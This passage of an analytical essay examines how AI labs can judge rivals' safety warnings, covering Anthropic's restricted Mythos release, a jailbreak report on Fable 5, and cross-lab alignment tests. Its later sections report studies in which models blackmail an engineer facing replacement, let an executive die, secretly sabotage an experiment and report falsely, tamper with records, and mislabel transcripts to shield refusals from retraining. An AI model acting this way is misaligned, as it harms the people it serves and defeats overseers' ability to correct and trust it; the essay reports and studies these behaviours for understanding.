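Even that overstates what the credits cost Anthropic. It valued them at its own planned prices of $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens, but it only had to supply the computing power, which presumably cost less. Software companies also commonly give large customers free trials, and these participants could keep using Mythos at full price once the credits ran out. A company that did not fear its model might have made the same offer, so the credits are almost no evidence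 of sincerity.

The sales that Anthropic gave up matter far more. It described Mythos as the best model yet at a range of coding tasks, but declined to sell it to most of the people who would have paid for it. Nobody outside the company can say how much revenue that cost, though it may have been less than it seems. In an internal memo, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, wrote that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" by not acquiring enough computing power. If she was right, Anthropic might have struggled to serve Mythos to everyone anyway. Dresser had an interest in criticizing a competitor, but her claim is at least plausible for a company growing that fast.

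Restricting Mythos became more expensive for Anthropic as the weeks passed. By early May, OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5, which Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) describes as nearly as good at finding and exploiting bugs, so customers who could not get Mythos had an alternative. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries but still no general release, because neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, anyone else had built strong enough safeguards. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. If that was right, each month of waiting used up a good part of any lead it had left.

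Anthropic's gains are just as hard to estimate. In the announcement, the company told the world's largest software buyers that it had the strongest model, and it introduced the model to many of them directly. By June it was also selling Claude Security, a product that uses Anthropic's publicly available models to scan code for flaws. The company had created alarm about software flaws and was selling a remedy, but a sincere company would also have wanted to supply one.

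The announcement also changed opinion in Washington. The analyst Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that the Mythos release had caused a "sea change" in AI policy. Anthropic may have welcomed the attention at first, but within months the government forced it to suspend two later models. CSET notes that signals can be "inadvertently costly". A rival judging whether a warning is sincere should ignore such costs, because costs are evidence of a company's beliefs only if the company expected them when it acted.

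The restriction is decent evidence that Anthropic believed its warning, mainly because it lasted. A company that didn't believe its own warning could have gotten most of the publicity in April, then claimed its safeguards were ready and lifted the restriction in May.

### Altman's charge and OpenAI's restriction

Altman answered Anthropic on April 21 in Core Memory's podcast episode *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026). According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he acknowledged that some of the case for restricting AI was "real" and that there would be legitimate safety concerns. But he said that if a company wanted control of AI for itself on the grounds that only it could be trusted, "fear-based marketing is probably the most effective way to justify that".

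He then compared the announcement to telling people that you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them. He imagined the company saying, "We will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million," but only to customers it had picked. The comparison is unfair about the price, since the $100 million in Anthropic's announcement was credit it was giving away. But Anthropic did choose who could defend themselves with the model, so that part of the comparison is fairer. Anyone left out had to hope that someone else would find their flaws first.

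The remark came after two tense weeks. Dresser's memo had already accused Anthropic of building its story on fear and restriction, and of wanting a small elite to control AI. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, replied that its leaders should "stop caricaturing Anthropic" when the companies urgently needed to cooperate on safety. The week of the Mythos announcement, a man had thrown a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and Altman had asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer, whose columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, pointed out that Altman had supplied a lot of that rhetoric himself. In 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

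On April 30, nine days after the podcast, Altman announced that OpenAI would offer its own security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only "to critical cyber defenders" at first. *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too* describes an application form with questions about applicants' credentials and how they planned to use the tool. The headline implies that this was hypocritical. A rival judging Anthropic's original warning would want to know why OpenAI restricted access.

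OpenAI may have found that the danger was real. It could see what its own model did without taking Anthropic's word for it. It also had an obvious commercial opportunity to sell everyone what Anthropic was withholding, and Altman had just prepared the public for that move. He passed up the opportunity and invited ridicule by restricting the tool.

Altman's own argument suggests a less flattering explanation. He called announcing a dangerous product and choosing who may have it "incredible marketing". If he is right, a company would want to copy the approach whether or not its product was dangerous. However, Axios reports that even vetted defenders could not use GPT-5.5-Cyber for certain tasks, such as stealing credentials or writing malware. These limits bring little publicity and annoy customers, so they make more sense if OpenAI was worried about misuse.

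The government could also have pressured OpenAI. Before the Mythos release, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reportedly questioned the heads of leading technology companies about the security of AI models, and by early May the White House was discussing executive action on model releases. An order followed on June 2. It asked companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before release, a period reportedly cut from 90 days after lobbyists intervened, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

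Officials' interest may have made OpenAI's April decision to restrict GPT-5.5-Cyber easier, but it probably wasn't the main cause. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations in June, it said that the government had asked it to and that it did not want such control to become usual. If the government had also asked for the April restriction, OpenAI would have had good reason to say so, particularly because people were calling Altman a hypocrite. Altman instead presented that restriction as OpenAI's own plan.

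OpenAI probably agreed with Anthropic about the danger but not about the remedy. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public entirely, while OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to everyone with stricter guardrails and restricted only the version with fewer. OpenAI's decision therefore supports the claim that these models could do serious damage in the wrong hands, but not the claim that Anthropic had to withhold Mythos entirely. Altman can also say, with some justification, that a form anyone may fill in is different from a list of chosen partners.

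### Admissions that would have come out anyway

Few admissions could embarrass an AI company more than OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. How much the disclosure shows about OpenAI's sincerity depends on whether the company could have kept quiet.

Suppose that admitting a breach costs a company $50 million in lost reputation, and being caught hiding one costs $200 million. If the chance of being caught is 80 percent, silence has an expected cost of $160 million, so any sensible company will confess. If the chance is 10 percent, the expected cost is only $20 million, so a company that confesses must have some other reason. With these figures, a rival learns something from the admission only if the chance of discovery was below 25 percent. It was surely higher, because Hugging Face had no reason to protect OpenAI.

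A disclosure like this is still useful evidence of the danger, but it isn't much evidence of the company's good character. It may even count against the company, because admitting that a model escaped is partly admitting that someone failed to contain it. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer and Brockman debated whether OpenAI had taken security seriously before the incident.

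Rosenstock describes a more hopeful way to read such admissions. She and Cailin O'Connor modelled players who meet repeatedly and can each gain in the short run by cheating the other. Players who cheated could then apologise to show that they meant to cooperate in future. Cooperation could survive false apologies if apologising was costly enough or hard enough to fake, if players met enough times, and if some players accepted apologies despite the risk of exploitation. The leading AI labs deal with each other constantly, so they meet the condition of repeated contact. It is less clear whether OpenAI's disclosure was costly enough.

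OpenAI's pause in training its most advanced models gave competitors time to catch up, which a confession did not. But a cynical company would also pause if it needed the time to repair its own security, because another breach would be bad for business. Any part of a pause that continued after the repairs were finished would give a rival better evidence that the company meant its warning.

### Employees who give up their shares

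Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the September calls for a slowdown, lost more by speaking than most company spokespeople do. He had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Huamani (2026) reports that he thought neither firm was acting responsibly. He left two months before any of his equity would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

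This meets Spence's condition better than anything a company did. A researcher who thought the danger was exaggerated, and wanted attention, could have collected the shares in November and then posted the same thread, losing only two months. Kokotajlo similarly refused in 2024 to sign away his right to criticise OpenAI, and in his case the sum at risk is known to be about $2 million.

Coxon did gain attention. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that his thread got 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Fame can be worth more than shares to someone who plans to write a book or start a rival institute. *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (State of AI, 2026) reports that Coxon left the AI industry altogether, which makes fame a less likely motive but doesn't rule it out.

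A resignation mainly shows what the person resigning believes. Coxon also spoke about what his employers believe. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he insists that the warnings are "not a marketing stunt" and that executives who choose sensible phrases for the press express fear in private. If that is accurate, the companies' public warnings understate what their leaders think, which is the opposite of what Altman and Sharka allege. Coxon was in a position to hear such conversations, and he had given up the shares that would have given him a financial reason to lie about them.

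His evidence is awkward for Anthropic, however, because people who sincerely fear a catastrophe but keep building what they fear are not behaving as the simple version of Spence's test predicts. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of extinction within the decade above 10 percent, but stayed in his job. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and then published a plan to keep building. For paddo, this means the dispute was never about the facts.

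Amodei risked little by agreeing, so his agreement alone seems a weak signal. Hubinger risked more, because he described his employer's product as a possible cause of human extinction a few weeks before the company was due to file its prospectus. Continuing to work on the technology doesn't prove that a warner is insincere. Someone who thinks that others will build it anyway, and less carefully, can fear it and still build it. To judge whether Amodei means what he says, a rival should look at choices that a frightened builder and an unworried one would make differently, such as how long to withhold Mythos.

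### What a false warning could cost in court

If the law imposed a large penalty risk on insincere warners but not on sincere ones, every warning would be a costly signal. American law does this for some statements, but mostly does not cover those that rivals have the most trouble judging.

California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their own models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. At its April revenue, Anthropic earned that much in about eighteen minutes. The rule doesn't cover warnings about another developer's models.

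Securities law has much larger penalties, because investors who lose money on a false statement can sue for their losses. But it pushes companies towards more warnings, because leaving a serious risk out of a prospectus exposes them to lawsuits and listing one that never materialises rarely does. When Anthropic prepared to describe the dangers of AI to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises American share sales, its lawyers would have wanted a thorough description whatever its executives believed. A warning in a prospectus is therefore little evidence that the company believes it.

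The same law that encourages a company to predict disaster discourages it from faking evidence that its model could cause one. If Anthropic had invented the thousands of vulnerabilities to make Mythos look powerful, investors who paid more for its shares as a result would have had a strong legal case against it.

The Lanham Act, the main federal law on trademarks and false advertising, lets a company sue a competitor that misrepresents its products in commercial advertising or promotion. A court can award up to three times the actual damages. If OpenAI had run advertisements falsely stating that Grok had no safeguards, xAI could have sued. But the Act covers statements of fact, and courts usually treat a phrase such as "completely irresponsible" as opinion. Barak's posts also might not have counted as advertising, because he wrote them on social media as an individual researcher.

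These laws have the same gap. They make it risky for a company to invent a specific fact about an existing product, but leave it free to say that AI might destroy the world by 2030. No court could find that forecast false before 2030, and it would be hard to prove that the company did not believe it. The law therefore gives a rival some reassurance when a competitor warns of a specific flaw, but very little when it warns of a future catastrophe.

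### How a promise loses its value

Anthropic's best-known attempt to bind itself was its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy set out levels of capability and the protections that each would require. If the company could not put the protections in place in time, it would pause. A warning under this policy that a model had reached a dangerous level would therefore have committed Anthropic to expensive safeguards or a halt. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

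From the start, the promise was less firm than it sounded. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor heading for imminent catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund note that many people still took the pledge as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter concedes that an earlier description of such commitments did not say explicitly whether a company would pause alone, but thinks it would be "kinda weird" to read in an exception for when others carried on.

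On February 24, 2026, six weeks before it announced Mythos, Anthropic replaced the pledge. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it now promises a delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them.

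Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic sees the industry in much this way, with the leading companies a few months apart. A pause would set Anthropic back most in such a race, so it has promised to hold back only when it would lose little by doing so.

The company's reason is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one stopped to add protections while others went on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger a pause.

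The more a company loses by sounding an alarm, the more a rival can trust the alarm, but the less it can trust silence. Rosenstock has this problem with costly signals in mind when she says that the cost must not be too heavy for the honest. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and can state that a risk is too high without pausing. It will probably give more warnings as a result, but it will lose less by each one, and Williams and Freund doubt that a report of unacceptable risk would provoke the reaction that a pause would have.

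Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says Anthropic abandoned commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Axios in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that all the labs "succumb to the incentives". He found Anthropic the most striking case because it had always talked "such a big game about safety".

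Anthropic's defenders can point out that it changed the rule openly, before the situation it feared had arisen, instead of waiting to break it. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively but came to agree, partly because they had never thought the company likely to pause. But if well-informed observers did not expect Anthropic to keep its old pledge, the pledge was already a weak signal, and rivals who had relied on it found this out only after others had.

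The revision should also affect how rivals treat the next promise from Anthropic or anyone else. A pledge works only if breaking it does serious harm to the company that made it. When Anthropic withdrew one in February, the visible consequences were mostly some angry posts and some lost trust among people who follow AI safety. Customers hardly seemed to mind. Around the same time, Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and within days Claude had risen to the top of Apple's download charts. Anthropic had given up government business for a principle, which is evidence of its sincerity, but the rise in downloads suggests that the next company to take such a stand may expect to profit from it.

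Restricted releases could lose their meaning in the same way. Rosenstock cites Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. In April 2026, withholding a model was unusual enough to suggest that a company was worried. By the summer, OpenAI had done it twice, once at the government's request. In October, Anthropic turned selective access into a standing programme with three tiers. Once customers and officials expect every powerful security model to have a restricted release, a company will restrict its model whether or not it is worried.

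The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy kept its competitor pledges. In April, Anthropic (2026) had clarified that it was free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, even when the policy didn't require it. It used that freedom in November, when it delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. The delay is stronger evidence of its beliefs than a promise to delay would have been, because Anthropic had already shown that it could withdraw such a promise.

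## Can the rival check the finding for itself?

A sacrifice can show that a company believes its own warning, but the company may still be wrong. A rival that can repeat the test does not need to rely on the warner's honesty or judgement. If an engineer follows a competitor's instructions and sees her own company's model leak customer data, the leak is real even if the competitor sent the instructions out of spite. A rival can sometimes also learn something from a competitor's refusal to show its evidence.

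### When silence becomes suspicious

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out what buyers should infer when a seller could prove a product's quality but does not. Their argument, called *unravelling*, also applies to warnings. Suppose a company has tested a rival's model and knows how often the model gives dangerous help. The rate is equally likely to be any multiple of 10 from 0 to 100 percent. The company wants people to think the rate is high. It can show its results at no cost or withhold them, but it cannot fake them.

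If every company stayed silent, people would assume a rate of 50 percent, the average. A company that had found 60 percent or more would then do better by showing its results. Only companies that had found 50 percent or less would stay silent, so people would lower their estimate to 25 percent, and companies that had found 30, 40 or 50 percent would show their results too. The estimate would drop to 10 percent, then to 5, and each time the silent companies with the highest rates would show their results. In the end, only a company that had found nothing would stay silent.

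A rival should therefore be very suspicious of a company that raises an alarm and could easily prove it but does not. The same reasoning applies to the accused company. xAI wanted people to think Grok 4 was safe, so Marks had some reason to infer from its silence that it had no good results to show. But silence can also mean that a company is slow to publish, and xAI did publish results five weeks later.

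Unravelling also requires people to know that the company has evidence. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that it stops early if they are unsure. In the example, suppose there is an even chance that the company never ran the test. A company that found a rate of 40 percent or less can now stay silent and pass for one that never ran it, and people should take silence to mean a rate of about 41 percent on average. Unravelling can also stop early because preparing evidence takes engineers' time and may reveal the company's methods or the abilities of a model it has not released. A company may decide that being believed is not worth the trouble.

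The hardest exception is evidence that is dangerous to share. Proof that a safeguard fails often shows how to defeat it, so a responsible company may withhold the details, just as a company with no evidence would. Many people doubted CTS Labs' report on AMD because it left out such details, although the flaws were real. The warner can show the details privately to the company that can fix the problem, as Project Zero does. The accused company can then check the claim, but its customers have to wait. The warner can also publish a *hash*, a short code computed from a document, and release the document itself after the fix. The hash proves that the warner did not write the details later, but not that they are correct.

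### What a receiver can do with each kind of evidence

A warner that shares evidence can share more or less of it. The table ranks five forms of shared evidence by how much each lets the receiver check for itself.

| Evidence | What the rival can do with it | What could still mislead the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | Decide whether to trust the warner | Anything the warner got wrong or made up |
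| Description of the test | Look for mistakes in the design and try to rebuild it | Details the warner left out |
| Transcripts | Read what the model did and judge how bad it was | The warner's choice of which transcripts to share |
| Test code | Run the test on its own models, vary it and count the failures | A test built around one model's weaknesses |
| Live demonstration on the rival's own system | See the failure happen under conditions it chooses | A failure that is real but rare or harmless |

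A live demonstration is the best proof that a failure can happen, but test code is better for measuring how often it does. A demonstration on equipment the warner has prepared is much weaker evidence than one on the rival's own system, because the rival cannot rule out a trick. Neither a demonstration nor test code shows how much harm the failure would cause, which was the main dispute in the most prominent case of 2026.

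### Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Two days later, Amazon called administration officials to share a report that its researchers had jailbroken Fable, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, but it also sells its own AI models.

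Anthropic had to respond before it knew what the evidence was. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without further details. A letter imposing export controls followed at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those who worked for Anthropic, and again gave no specifics, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Since the company could not check its users' nationality, it shut the models off for everyone.

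David Sacks gave the administration's account the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way past the barrier between Fable and the full cyber abilities of Mythos, and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said that the government had acted "reluctantly". He also accused Anthropic of inconsistency for lobbying for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon and then saying that a way around its safeguards was not serious. In Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic said that the company had never refused to fix anything.

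Anthropic did not deny that the technique worked. It objected that the flaws Fable had found were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Its fuller comparison in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later showed that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all identified the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic lists could do the same, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5.

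Anthropic had obvious reasons to downplay the report, but anyone with the report could repeat this comparison. The comparison resembles the University of Michigan's check on the St. Jude error messages. In both cases, the observation was real, and the researchers asked whether it would have looked the same without the alleged danger.

Few outsiders had the report, however. Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and built Microsoft's first programme of rewards for reporting flaws, thought she was the only independent expert who had read it. Amazon's researchers had given the models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that Fable did only what defenders need from such a model, and that the order was "heavy-handed and hasty". She serves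 on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. But Anthropic chose her and gave her the report, so her opinion is more useful for its technical detail than as evidence of what other experts would have thought.

In an open letter, dozens of other security specialists asked the government to lift the controls. They described models of this class as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The signatories knew from their own work what rival models could do. But Moussouris acknowledges that they had not read Amazon's report, so their letter can't confirm her reading of it.

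People described the report differently. Moussouris thought it showed routine defence. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from a newsletter that discloses AI researcher Andrew Ng's seat on Amazon's board, says the researchers obtained "information about how to conduct a cyberattack". Both descriptions could be fair, since attackers and defenders can use the same knowledge of a flaw. A reader without the report could not tell which was more accurate.

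### Did the finding justify the alarm?

Anthropic reproduced Amazon's finding and trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests), which it says blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. The fix shows that the technique existed, but it is little evidence of how dangerous the technique was. A fix by the accused company is normally good evidence that a warning mattered, but Anthropic could hardly have refused to make this one, because Sacks had said that the administration wanted to lift the controls once the company patched the jailbreak.

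The comparison with other models does not fully answer the government's concern either. An official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as threats because none of them reached the level of Mythos. On this view, what Fable produced under the jailbreak matters less than the fact that somebody got past its safeguards within days. The next person to do so might obtain something that only Mythos could provide, and that risk would be no lower even if GPT-5.5 could match everything in Amazon's report.

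Anthropic also had an answer to this argument. It sets Fable's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. A jailbreak can get some of these probably harmless requests past the classifiers without unlocking dangerous abilities, and Anthropic says Amazon's did only that. If so, the technique should fail on plainly harmful requests. Anthropic reported that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and that no tester had found a *universal* jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. This is a better defence than pointing to GPT-5.5, but it was harder for outsiders to check, because they would have needed both the report and permission to attempt harmful requests.

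The public evidence supports a quick repair much better than it supports withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of people, but the government may have had other evidence. An official told Fox Business that five more companies had found a way to access Mythos's full abilities, whereas Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. Tom's Hardware also cites a Semafor report that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. If either claim was true, the order was easier to defend than it would be on Amazon's report alone, but the government published nothing that would let anyone check.

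The controls ended on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed, by Anthropic's account, that they were "extraordinarily strong". Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been wrong about the fix, but right that it would make the model worse for defenders, since Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding.

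Amazon's motives were mixed. It competes with Anthropic, but a blow to Anthropic also hurt Amazon's investment and interrupted its own sales of Fable to cloud customers. Knowing only this, Anthropic would have had trouble deciding how far to discount the report, but it no longer needed to decide once it had reproduced the finding. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks. That would make the report a response to a request, but according to Axios, Amazon placed the call.

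Afterwards, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same. Anthropic benefits from a scale that makes its incident look minor, but the criterion is sensible, and a developer could apply it to a competitor's report within a day or two.

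### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

The dispute over Fable began with a report that the accused company had not seen. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more orderly method, in which each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. Each relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, and both published their results in August.

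OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 against four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and two that reason at length before answering, o3 and o4-mini. The results did not consistently favour either company. Both Claude models and o3 had perfect scores in a test of whether a model would reveal a secret password. In tests of factual questions without web access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions. In one of these tests, about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models but also made up more.

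OpenAI measured *scheming*, in which a model pursues a goal by deceiving the people it works for, by running 13 simulated tasks 100 times each. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then faced a situation where using it would produce a much better result. On average, the two companies' models performed almost equally. The best and worst performers at each company were both reasoning models.

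The jailbreak test shows how a company's own test can favour its product without anyone intending it. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, for instance by translating it or asking about the past. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but when OpenAI's researchers read the answers, they concluded that most of the gap came from the automatic grader's mistakes. When one question asked how a landlord could hide discrimination against tenants, the grader passed Sonnet's blunt refusal but failed Opus's explanation of which selection criteria were lawful, although it was just as safe. The grader made such mistakes with every model, but more often with the Claude models.

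Some of the tests probably favoured Claude. In one, human testers had looked for conversations that would lead particular OpenAI models to break their instructions, and OpenAI replayed those conversations to Claude. Any model should do better on conversations chosen to make a different model fail. OpenAI acknowledged this and warned against direct comparisons and sweeping claims. A reader who saw only the scores would have missed both biases. The report's example answers, the kind of evidence in the third row of the table, let anyone judge the grader's mistakes.

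Anthropic found no serious misalignment in OpenAI's models but did find weaknesses. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including giving detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI did not dispute these findings. It wrote that they broadly matched its own priorities and that its tests had shown similar strengths in its reasoning models.

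OpenAI could accept the criticism more easily because it had launched GPT-5 earlier that month and could say the new model had improved in these areas. Both companies had also agreed to the exercise and were equally exposed, so neither could gain much by exaggerating. The exercise shows that engineers can accept a competitor's findings when they can compare them with their own, but it provides less evidence about how they would respond to an uninvited warning during a product launch.

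### Would other companies' models blackmail someone?

Anthropic ran its best-known test of rivals' models without an invitation. The study, *Agentic Misalignment*, was published in June 2025 and covered 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Its main experiment began as a test of Claude Opus 4. The researchers gave the model access to a fictional company's emails, which revealed that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model could accept its replacement or threaten to expose him.

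Most of the leading models chose blackmail. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports rates of 96 percent for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 percent for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die. The researchers argued that this consistency across developers suggested "a more fundamental risk" than a quirk of one company's training.

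Critics objected that the scenarios were contrived, and Anthropic largely agreed. It said it had deliberately forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm", and it called the lethal scenario "extremely contrived". Real workplaces usually offer other options, such as raising an objection. A model trained on many stories about rebellious machines may also respond to the scenario as if it were one of those stories.

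A member of Anthropic's alignment team later told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The comment gave the critics more material, and a rival could fairly conclude that Anthropic chose the scenario partly for its effect on an audience.

Anthropic can reply that a stress test is supposed to be extreme. Engineers load a bridge far beyond normal traffic to find out where it breaks. Developers were also about to give AI agents much more access to company email. Anthropic's own model tied for the highest rate that Nolan reports, which suggests that the study wasn't designed only to embarrass competitors.

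Both sides are right about different claims. The study showed that models from several developers could choose blackmail when they had few alternatives, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use. The 96 percent rate measures how often the scenario produced the behaviour, and Anthropic never presented it as a forecast. A rival that dismissed the whole study as contrived would have ignored a real weakness. Customers would have been far too alarmed if they had read the figure as the chance of blackmail at the office.

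### The 2026 repeats

A year later, newer models mostly avoided the harmful behaviour. For *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), researchers rebuilt the blackmail scenario and another about corporate espionage, with the same tools and instructions as the published versions. The models clearly refused in the espionage scenario. In the blackmail scenario, some answers ran out of space, but they were heading towards refusal. The researchers did not conclude that the danger had gone. They said a real test would need harder, less public scenarios.

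Anthropic's own experience explains the caution. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes training a model on scenarios much like the test. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples in which the assistant also explained its values reduced it to about 3 percent. But this kind of training did not improve the model's behaviour in less similar tests. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, but not Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, yet it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

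Other training did carry over. The researchers trained a model to advise users facing ethical dilemmas, a task that looks quite unlike the blackmail test. This training produced the same improvement on the blackmail test with about a twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better on a broader set of tests. Two models with the same clean score on the blackmail test may therefore differ greatly in how safe they are.

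Researchers who want to know whether the underlying problem remains have to write new scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) did this with models from six developers, running each scenario 20 times per model and publishing the transcripts. In one scenario, the model worked for an AI lab and had ethical objections to an experiment that the lab insisted on running. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run it replaced the key data with zeros and reported that everything had gone to plan. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly, though most sometimes did so openly.

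In another scenario, a founder wanted help hiding a suspicious payment from investors. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19 and GPT-5.5 in 13, while Anthropic's models did so in 0 to 8 of 20. Several of the researchers work with or for Anthropic, so a competitor might suspect them of choosing a test that favored its models.

But the same publication reports a test in which Anthropic's models did much worse than the others. The researchers asked models to label transcripts in which an AI had refused an order on ethical grounds, and told them that developers would use the label "non-compliant" to train such refusals away. Claude Mythos Preview gave a false label 86 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for GPT-5.5. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that a truthful label would protect the refusals, Mythos Preview's rate fell to 17 percent.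 It apparently chose its answer based on its opinion of the consequences.

Lynch and colleagues warn readers not to rank companies by any of these results. They searched for scenarios that would make particular models fail, so a model may have a low score only because nobody found the right scenario for it. The labelling test may have been unfair to Claude models in the same way, because it used refusals on subjects they seem to care about. A rival can instead read the published transcripts and decide whether a given failure would matter in its own products.

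### Why a clean result is hard to read

If a developer responds to one of these warnings by repeating the test on its own model and nothing goes wrong, the model may be safe, but there are at least four other explanations. The developer may have run the test too few times or rebuilt it badly, the model may have recognised the test, or earlier training may have removed the symptom and left the cause.

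Small samples alone leave a clean result in doubt. If a model misbehaves in 10 percent of runs, there is a 12 percent chance that 20 runs will all be clean. The standard 95 percent interval for a score of 0 out of 20 extends up to about 16 percent, and a company with millions of users could not ignore a failure that common.

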